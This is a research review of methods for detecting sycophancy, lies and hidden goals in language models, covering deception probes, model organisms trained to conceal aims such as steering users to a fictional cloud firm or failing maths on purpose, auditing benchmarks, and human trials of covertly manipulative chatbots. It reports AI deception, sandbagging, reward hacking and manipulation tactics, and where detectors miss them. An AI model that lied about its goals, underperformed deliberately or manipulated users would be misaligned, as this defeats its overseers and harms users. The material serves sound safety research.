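In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity was 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Steering the model along the direction for one behaviour changed that behaviour and hardly affected the other two.

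This result is encouraging for detecting missing warrant, because the activations separate agreement that the facts support from agreement that they don't, even when the wording is the same. The method works here because the model can do the arithmetic, but the model could not tell whether a shop's offer really ends at midnight. The result also doesn't prove that the false agreement is aimed at approval, since the model might repeat a false claim for other reasons. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty and deception.

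Bajwa and Poesio used the same data to train sycophancy probes on a smaller model, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.88 on arithmetic. They acknowledge they didn't check whether this probe was only detecting replies that repeat the user's claim. In the training data, all the sycophantic replies do this, and so do 29% of the honest ones. If the arithmetic test has the same mix, a probe that detected only repetition would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86.

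O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, went on to change the features they found. They trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to recognize sycophantic answers, and used its weights to pick out about 3% of the neurons in the relevant layers of two Gemma models. Then they froze everything else and trained only those neurons on answers that don't defer to the user. Three of their tests measure how often a model prefers the answer that matches the user's stated view:

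| Topic of the questions | Gemma-2-2B, before | After | Gemma-2-9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91% | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 99% | 61% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 74% | 86% |

Agreement fell on two topics but rose on politics, which O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless list among the improvements. A model that ignored the user's view would presumably score about 50%, but so would one that had started answering at random. On a separate test, both models also became slightly more likely to accept users' delusional statements.

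It is doubtful that the probe isolated approval-seeking. In its training data, all the sycophantic answers and none of the others responded to prompts that contained a false belief, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the user had stated an opinion. The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for the probe on sparse-autoencoder features, 93% to 100% in one place and about 80% in another.

The researchers did not train a random 3% of the neurons for comparison. The training examples taught the models to disagree with users, so the drop in agreement on philosophy might have happened whichever neurons the researchers had chosen.

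## Deception probes and hidden goals

A chatbot with a hidden aim may have to lie when a user asks about that aim. Researchers have built many probes for deception, and such a probe might expose the aim indirectly by detecting the lie.

### Probes trained on unfinished facts

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of the false sentence. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how the training works:

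1. One version of the instructions tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. The researchers supply the reply themselves. It states a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, in the same words under both instructions.
3. They discard the activations for the last five tokens. The probe gets only something like "The blue whale is the", which doesn't show whether the sentence will be true.
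4. A logistic regression learns to predict from the remaining activations which instruction the model had received.

Although the probe was trained on trivia, it had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores whole replies. After correcting this, they found that the probe caught 73% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The correction does not change the AUROC.

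The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions on the smaller Gemma 2 9B. On questions where the model knew the answer but had an incentive to lie, the AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing.

Some of these failures make sense given how the training examples are labelled. The probe learns to recognise a model instructed to play a deceptive person, and a model helping a novelist may be in a similar state without deceiving anybody.

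### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intention. Their probes are meant to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false. In their notation, a reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement s for which

Bel_M(not s | C)

A statement s is a knowing falsehood if the model M believes s to be false in the context C, where C is everything that came before the reply. Such a statement can still be true if the model's belief is wrong.

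Everything then depends on what counts as a belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds:

- **Evidence in the context.** For instance, a tool has just reported that a booking failed. A model that tells the user it succeeded is stating a falsehood that anyone with the full transcript can check.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model gives one answer under pressure and a different one after researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. They take the second answer as its belief.
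- **Training.** The model does well on training data that it could predict well only by taking the statement to be true. This covers well-known facts and also goals that researchers train into a model.

A falsehood is *contextual* if it rests on the first ground and *introspective* otherwise. When a model denies having a hidden goal, a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether it is lying.

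Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label is correct for any competent model. The researchers assembled FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer may be honest or deceptive, and so may the reply to the question. "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others, so a probe can't succeed by learning which word liars use. Using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the reference, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that most of the conversations are artificial and few include written reasoning.

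They trained four kinds of probe on this data. The simplest averages ordinary linear probes from six layers. The *axial probe* is a small neural network that combines information across tokens and layers, and it makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents a concept. For the 27-billion-parameter model used in the hidden-goal tests, the axial probe has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the simplest probe.

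To test a reply, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply both possible answers in turn:

score = probe("Yes.") − probe("No.")

The score is the probe's value on "Yes" minus its value on "No". If the model has just lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" admits the first one, so the score should be high. For example, values of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.7. After an honest reply, the two values should be roughly reversed. Subtracting cancels anything about the conversation that raises both values equally, such as a suspicious topic.

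### The same denial, true and false

One test uses *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Two organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which would have revealed the goal, so a judge with only the text would have no basis for telling the lie from the truth. The axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

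This is the clearest evidence so far that a probe on a writing model can detect something its text doesn't reveal. The two organisms have different weights, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Evidence from another organism, which has a hidden commercial goal, largely resolves this concern.

The researchers trained this organism to steer users who ask about graphics processors towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. It does this only when a line in its instructions marks the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally for users on the free tier. On held-out questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free users.

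When the model denied the goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. The weights were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The line about the customer can't explain it alone either, because the probe rarely flagged the model's honest denials of other goals to enterprise customers.

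Across all eight organisms tested, the results are less impressive. The table compares the axial probe with two alternatives. *Self-report* asks the model whether it was truthful and uses the probabilities it assigns to admitting or denying a lie. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, in this case whether the assistant had responded truthfully. The last three columns show the share of lies each method caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

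| Hidden behaviour that the model denies | Probe AUROC | Probe | Self-report | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering customers to Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Deflecting requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| Praising the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 43% | 44% |
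| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% | 88% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| Failing maths questions on purpose | 0.63 | 5% | 6% | 6% |

For the self-promoting model, the probe missed five out of six lies at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.90. Self-report did about as well as the probe overall, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. On these models, an auditor could get much of the probe's benefit by asking a follow-up question and looking at the probabilities of the answers.

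The maths result shows a difficulty with tests of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not really believe it has the goal in these conversations, in which case its denials wouldn't be lies. As some evidence for this, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. But if every lie a probe misses can be explained this way, it becomes hard to say when the probe has failed.

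The researchers also ran two tests without specially trained organisms. In one, they found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave hints that led it to change its answer. On models of 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe detected almost perfectly whether the changed answer matched the model's earlier belief, but so did self-report. In the other, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and every probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This test is less demanding than the paired denials because the false answers differ from the true ones in wording.

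### Why Cooney and colleagues found so much less

Seven of the eight model organisms come from Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who had concluded a few months earlier that probes barely work on them.

On a common definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it asserts. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence of belief in most of them, which was a good reason to build new ones. The new organisms state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and usually act on it in new situations. For instance, the one that secretly takes the user to be a woman translates "I went to the bakery" into French with a feminine ending, then denies knowing the user's gender.

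They compared four detectors on models instructed to lie and on these trained organisms. The first was a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method. The second was a new probe that uses the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a language-model judge that could read the written reasoning. The researchers scored all of them by *balanced accuracy*:

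balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. But the researchers had kept only lies that were evident in the reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

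Part of the disagreement with Hollinsworth and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Both of Cooney's probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained organisms, so even the one with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Its threshold, set on ordinary chats, was in the wrong place. In the newer results, the axial probe had a median recall of 37% at a false-positive rate of about 2% on the seven shared types of organism. That gives a balanced accuracy of (0.37 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for Cooney's better probe.

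The rest of the difference is real, since the axial probe's median AUROC on those seven is 0.90. The larger network probably isn't the reason, because the simple linear probes trained on FIBS had a median of 0.89. The more varied training data may have helped. But self-report needs no training data and had a median of 0.91, so how the question is asked may matter more. Cooney's second probe let the model reason before it answered the follow-up question, which may have let it return to its cover story. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning and supplied the answers themselves.

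Neither set of results lets us say confidently that a given model has no hidden goal, which Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope" for lie detectors. They think it more plausible that a detector could be one tool among several. They also found that all four detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie, which is encouraging for newer systems.

### Frightening people with true facts

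Suppose a company that sells water filters runs a chatbot, and a parent asks it whether the tap water is safe for a baby. The chatbot replies:

> Tests last year found lead in the tap water of 40 homes in your county. Lead can permanently harm a baby's brain, and you can't see or taste it. Many cheap filters don't remove it.

Suppose all of this is true. The chatbot also has the test report, which shows that the county tested 20,000 homes and that all 40 had old lead pipes. The parent has mentioned that their house was built in 2015. The reply is meant to scare the parent into buying, but the facts don't warrant much fear.

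A perfect probe for falsehoods the model knows are false should not flag this reply, because the model believes every sentence in it. If the auditor asks "Did you respond truthfully?", "Yes" is arguably true as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues write that they don't aim to detect deceptive intent or misleading but true statements. For example, the probe detected their Bird Labs organism denying its goal, but the organism's recommendations could be accurate, and the instructions behind its training prohibited inventing prices.

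A broader definition would include the water example. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to create a belief the communicator considers false, including by concealing or manipulating "factual and/or emotional information". Its version for language models keeps concealment but drops emotional information. Under that version, the chatbot deceives the parent if it conceals the rest of the report to make them believe their water is probably dangerous, but not if the parent understands the odds and panics anyway.

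An auditor could try to elicit a lie about a hidden aim by asking the model about it. If the auditor asks "Were you trying to frighten the user into buying a filter?", a model that was knowingly doing so would be lying if it said no. The hidden-goal tests work this way. However, the auditor has to guess the aim first, and the model has to represent it as an aim. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings nearly always defended their harmful advice as good for the user. If a model believes such a defence, its denial is sincere, so there is no lie to detect.

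A lie detector also flags lies that manipulate nobody, such as an assistant's fib to protect a surprise party. It doesn't test whether the intended reaction is warranted either, although a claim the model knows to be false can hardly support that reaction.

### From one kind of lie to another

One could train a new probe on half-truths, or use one trained on lies and hope it transfers. Most evidence suggests that probes transfer poorly, even from one kind of lie to another.

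Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what most affects their performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation, while the layer, the facts used for training and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including "false alarm" and "partial truth", which resemble the water example, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Probes trained with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.69. The best single type of new instructions raised the average to 0.72, and choosing the best type for each dataset raised it to 0.80.

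The last figure is inflated, because the researchers chose each winner after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will usually beat the original partly by luck. They report that matched probes often did better on synthetic data too, where the type was known in advance. Some gains are also too large to dismiss. For example, instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the earlier score of 0.37 to 0.70. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

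*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four types of lie told by other models. A logistic regression on a late layer of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model posed as something it wasn't, such as a human, but 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest replies above lies, so it had detected a real difference between them but scored it in the wrong direction. A probe trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93, which shows that the activations did contain the information needed to distinguish lies from honest replies.

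Moustafa and colleagues also used fabrications, omissions and exaggerations as training data, and concluded that the type of lie substantially changes how detectable it is. They began with fabrications alone because the complete truth is often unavailable for the other two types. Anyone labeling the chatbot's reply about lead without the county's report would face the same problem.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer a partial remedy. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. A probe restricted to about 8 to 15 well-chosen components transferred much better, but finding those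 components required labelled examples from the new test.

To avoid needing such examples, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how general the contrast seemed. Keeping only the 19 best-rated components raised the weaker insider-trading score from 0.71 to 0.88, but the underperformance score only from 0.61 to 0.66. Ordinary probes seem to rely on features specific to their training set even when more general ones are available. However, the result comes from one small model and one training set, and the method has not been tested on anything like a true but misleading statement.

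Deception may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. *Caught in the Act* (2025) removed the direction that one probe had used, trained another probe on what remained, and found that several distinct directions carry information about deception. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), sparse-autoencoder features labeled as deception-related failed to identify clear strategic lies, although they did show some useful patterns in insider-trading scenarios.

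### Can auditors find the aim itself?

A lie detector can confirm a suspicion about a model's aim, but someone must first have that suspicion. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can find an aim without being told what to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The intended reaction was a high score from a program, so the case resembles that of the booking assistant that learned to please its raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public version of the model for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*,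 2025).

Human teams can investigate a model only once, because afterwards they know its hidden behaviour. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it.

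Several of the 14 would influence the user. Only the definition of *Emotional Bond* includes the intended reaction: the model secretly wants the user to become attached and steers conversations that way. *Flattery* and *Self Promotion* are presumably meant to win goodwill. *Secret Loyalty* favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and *Anti AI Regulation* casts doubt on specific laws, so both could shift political opinions. Most of the others, such as faking the solution to a programming problem, have less to do with persuasion.

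The agent reliably found emotional bonding, flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, without needing access to activations, because these behaviours show up in ordinary answers. In the lie-detection tests, by contrast, the probe caught only 17% of the self-promoting organism's denials. The base models differ, but it may well be easier to notice a model promoting itself than to catch it lying about doing so.

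Internal tools helped more with the political behaviour. The easiest version of Anti AI Regulation to audit had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 with sparse-autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. With an activation oracle, which described the activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Two tools that didn't use activations led to success in 15 runs each. One forces the model to begin its answers in various ways, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format.

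The pattern was similar across the benchmark. Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, while the best tool, which continues plain text, succeeded in 58.0%. Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on comparable models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models trained more intensively to conceal their behaviour.

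Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead the agent to the right guess. It ignored some tools, misread the output of others, or followed false leads. Steering a model towards honesty did worst, at 22.3%, because the steered models often claimed faults they didn't have. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so these results reflect how this agent used the tools more than what activations contain.

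The base model, Llama 3.3 70B, gives false confessions even without steering or hidden training. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about four of the AuditBench behaviours, including self-promotion, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were confessions. AuditBench can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. Each run also allows ten guesses, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who had to name one aim and defend it.

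Detecting a behaviour also doesn't fully reveal its aim. A chatbot might be warm because its user is grieving, or because its operator wants the user to keep coming back, and many of its answers would be the same in both cases. AuditBench has no pairs of cases like this, where the behaviour matches but the aim differs. The Bird Labs organism suggests how to make them. Researchers could train one model to comfort users for their own sake on one tier and to seek their attachment on the other, then test whether an oracle or a probe can identify the aim when the comforting words are the same.

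## Human trials: does detected manipulation predict changed minds?

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on whether they matched a label, a planted instruction or a known lie. A covert ad counts as an ad even if nobody buys the product, and an answer in the ten-category testbed can count as manipulative without steering anyone. To find out whether detected manipulation also changes minds, researchers have to let people talk to the chatbot and measure their reactions.

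In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in the US and the UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains each conversation, the aim the researchers gave the chatbot, and the participant's belief before and after the conversation.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

Each participant picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In about a third of the conversations, hidden instructions gave the chatbot a harmful incentive, such as making the user dependent on it or selling something. In another third, the hidden incentive was prosocial, and in the rest there was none. Within each group, some chatbots also received a profile of the participant's background, values and personality. The prompts with an incentive also encouraged manipulative tactics, so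 the study can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the tactics.

Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers had written each statement to fit the hidden incentive. For example, someone who asked about investing rated "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial", and someone who felt lonely rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first.

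The average shift was 3.3 points, with a median close to zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points. Harmful incentives moved people significantly more than prosocial ones did. Giving the chatbot a profile made no detectable difference with either kind of incentive. Without a hidden incentive, the average shift was −0.5 points with a profile and 3.5 without one. The 3.5-point shift is only weak evidence of a drift, because one of the two tests fell just short of significance. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced shifts of nearly the same size.

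A shift on this slider isn't necessarily harmful. One of the statements is that AI tools in education can help people learn, and a participant might come to agree with that for good reasons.

### Detector scores and the size of the shift

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing manipulation detection methods could identify the conversations that had changed people's minds the most. They list four sources for their prompts. MentalManip is a 2024 dataset of manipulative film dialogue, AI-LieDar studies when simulated agents lie to be useful, and CLAIM looks for manipulation in courtroom transcripts. The fourth is Jaipersaud and colleagues' work on persuasion, although Shen and colleagues used prompts instead of that work's probes.

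Most of the scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift. The best correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues attribute it to PersuSafety, a benchmark of unethical persuasion that is missing from their list of tested frameworks. In an earlier version of the text, they attributed it to a different work.

They describe the result as a "critical disconnect" in how researchers evaluate safety. It is certainly a problem for anyone who hoped to use such a score to find the most affected users. But it doesn't show that the frameworks fail to recognize manipulation, because a person's belief shift is a poor measure of what the manipulation did to them. People place a slider a little differently the second time, and a few minutes of thinking about a question can change their minds without any outside pressure. In the two conditions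 with no hidden incentive, belief shifts had standard deviations of 23.3 and 20.5 points, about the same as in the whole sample.

The test also used the absolute size of the shift, so a move of 15 points away from the chatbot's goal counted as much as one towards it. Suppose shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22, and a hidden incentive raises the average shift from 1.5 points to 5. The average absolute shift rises only from about 17.6 points to 18.0. If two-thirds of the conversations have an incentive, even a detector that classified every conversation correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.01 with the absolute shift. The correlation of 0.137 is surprisingly high by comparison, and the detector may have been responding to something other than the hidden incentive, such as how argumentative the conversation was.

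A fairer test would check whether the scores separate conversations with a hidden incentive from those without one. PUPPET is well suited to this because the researchers assigned the incentives, so they are already known. Having a judge read the transcript and choose among the study's five types of incentive would also directly test whether it can infer the intended reaction.

### Asking models to predict the shift

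Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict the belief shift. Each model received the conversation, the belief statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. In one version it also received the participant's profile. Their predictions could be scored against what the participants reported, unlike those of the models that predicted readers' feelings about headlines. The participants' average shift was 3.3 points.

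| Model | Correlation with actual shift | With profile | Average predicted shift | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

GPT-4o underestimated the shifts, Llama and Gemini overestimated them, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right on average until it received the profiles. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that the models systematically underestimate the shifts. The revised abstract describes errors in both directions.

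These correlations are far higher than those of the manipulation detectors, but the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. The predictors had to match the direction of the shift as well as its size, so the problem with absolute shifts didn't affect them. They also had the first rating, which helps a lot. Someone who starts at 5 or 95 has little room to move further from the middle, so a program could do fairly well by guessing that everyone will drift towards it.

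How well it would do depends on how closely the two ratings agree. If both sets of ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then the correlation between the actual shift and a guess based only on the first rating is

r = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ = 0.7, r is 0.39, about as good as DeepSeek's result without profiles. The true value of ρ in this study may be higher or lower. The researchers' comparison of the four models has no baseline of this kind, so it's unclear how much information the models got from the conversation.

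The errors are also not very impressive. A program that always predicted no change would have a root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of about 22 points, compared with 20.0 for GPT-4o and 21.9 for Llama. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, though some of the variation is probably impossible to predict from a transcript.

A bigger limitation for inferring intentions is that the researchers told the models which belief to look at. The statement about high-risk investments comes from the incentive to make people invest more, so a predictor that receives it doesn't have to infer the chatbot's goal. An auditor with an ordinary transcript would first have to guess which of the user's many beliefs the chatbot was trying to change. The manipulation detectors weren't given this hint, which is another reason not to compare the two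 sets of scores.

### A hidden objective with and without tactics

In PUPPET, the hidden incentive always came with manipulative tactics. An earlier trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate the two. It recruited 233 people through WeChat and Prolific and gave each of them three hypothetical decisions. Half the participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the other half chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

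Each decision had four options. One was best for the person described, and the researchers designed the other three to be harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with hidden subscription costs. For emotional decisions, they included withdrawing from the problem and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

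Some participants talked to a neutral assistant. Others talked to one with a hidden objective, which was to steer them to one particular harmful option. A third group talked to an assistant that had the same objective and also a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency. These are the shares of decisions that changed for the worse or for the better:

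| Assistant | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the results and the detailed statistics. For purchases, the abstract instead gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective, and gives no explanation for the difference. Switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a change for the worse, which partly explains why the neutral assistant's figure is so high.

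The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect. But with 114 purchase decisions in each of the two manipulative groups, a difference of up to about 13 percentage points could have gone undetected. The actual uncertainty is greater because each person made three of these decisions.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to influence people, but their assistant had more than an objective. It could earn 100 points for getting the participant to choose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The researchers also gave it the participant's personality traits and told it to consider the vulnerabilities that go with them. The comparison instead shows that a capable model with a strong incentive doesn't need a list of tactics, presumably because it has already learned many of them.

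That is a problem for any detector built around a list. The researchers counted the tactics the third assistant used, and the most common were pleasant ones. Pleasure induction, their term for linking the harmful option to good feelings ("Just think how happy you'll be"), appeared in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. Guilt trips and urgency each appeared in about 5% of replies or less in both settings. A judge that looked mainly for fear, guilt and false deadlines would have missed most of what this assistant did.

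Most participants didn't notice the manipulation either. When asked for their impressions of the purchasing assistant, 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics and none of those with the neutral assistant. The difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance, but the explicit tactics may mostly have made the manipulation easier to spot. Most people with either manipulative assistant still described it as helpful.

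### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest trial to measure both a model's manipulative cues and whether people changed their minds. It involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and the judge mentioned earlier counted its manipulative cues.

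The participants first gave an opinion, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. About a third then talked to Gemini when it had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, and another third talked to it when it had only the goal. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments. This is a stricter comparison than giving them no information, because Gemini had to sway people more than the cards did to show an effect.

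The researchers counted two kinds of changed belief. A *flip* means someone who began on the other side of the scale ended on the chatbot's side. *Strengthening* means someone who was neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way moved further toward its side. They also measured two kinds of action. In the policy trials, participants could offer to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance trials, they could ask to see an adviser or stake bonus money on their chosen investment strategy. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but the participants thought their own money was at stake.

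On public policy, the explicit instructions raised the share of replies with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. If cues occurred independently, about 84% of five-reply conversations with these instructions would contain at least one, compared with 37% without them. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in outcomes between the two versions. Both were more effective than the cards at flipping beliefs, strengthening them and getting people to sign petitions. Each condition had an average of about 1,100 people per domain, so the study would probably have detected a large difference but might have missed one of a few percentage points.

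In finance, explicit instructions did strengthen more people's beliefs, and in health they reversed more. But the researchers counted cues only for public policy, so they can't say whether the extra cues caused these differences.

The researchers also compared individual cues with outcomes in the policy conversations. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were *less* likely to end with the person agreeing with the chatbot or acting on its view. Conversations in which the chatbot maligned other groups or made people doubt the world around them were more likely to end in a changed belief. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

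Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have resorted to them when someone was already resisting. We can't tell which from the correlations. To find out, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations include an appeal to fear. Whatever the cause, a detector that counted all eight cues equally would give the same score to conversations that tended to succeed and conversations that tended to fail.

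The results also depended on the setting. Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the health and policy trials, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. So even if a cue predicted success with Americans thinking about investments, it might not do so for Indians choosing a supplement.

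### Influence without any obvious cue

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an even larger persuasion study, testing 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. AISI announced the study's publication in *Science* in December 2025. Akbulut and colleagues summarize it as finding that persuasion depended most on how rich in facts the model's replies were, and less on personalization and model size. The smaller effect of personalization fits PUPPET's finding that profiles made no difference.

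A reply full of false or one-sided factual claims could be the most effective manipulation available, yet it may contain none of the usual emotional cues, such as guilt, urgency or flattery, that would distinguish it from ordinary persuasion.

Some influence also takes longer than a single conversation. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, describes studies that followed people who used AI for companionship and found that, over time, they wanted more of it but enjoyed it less. People became most attached to AI that sought a relationship to a moderate degree, so again the most blatant behaviour wasn't the most effective. Measuring beliefs on a slider before and after one chat would miss this pattern, because someone might report the same beliefs every evening and still be unable to stop using the AI.

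### Attempts and effects

One response is that a detector is meant to identify attempts at manipulation, not predict their effects. If a caller pretends to be from the bank and the customer hangs up, the caller has still tried to manipulate someone. Akbulut and colleagues call this *process harm* because the attempt itself fails to respect a person's ability to decide. They distinguish it from *outcome harm*, which also requires that the attempt succeed and leave the person worse off. On this view, flagging a failed attempt is correct, and the near-zero correlations in PUPPET are not evidence against the detector.

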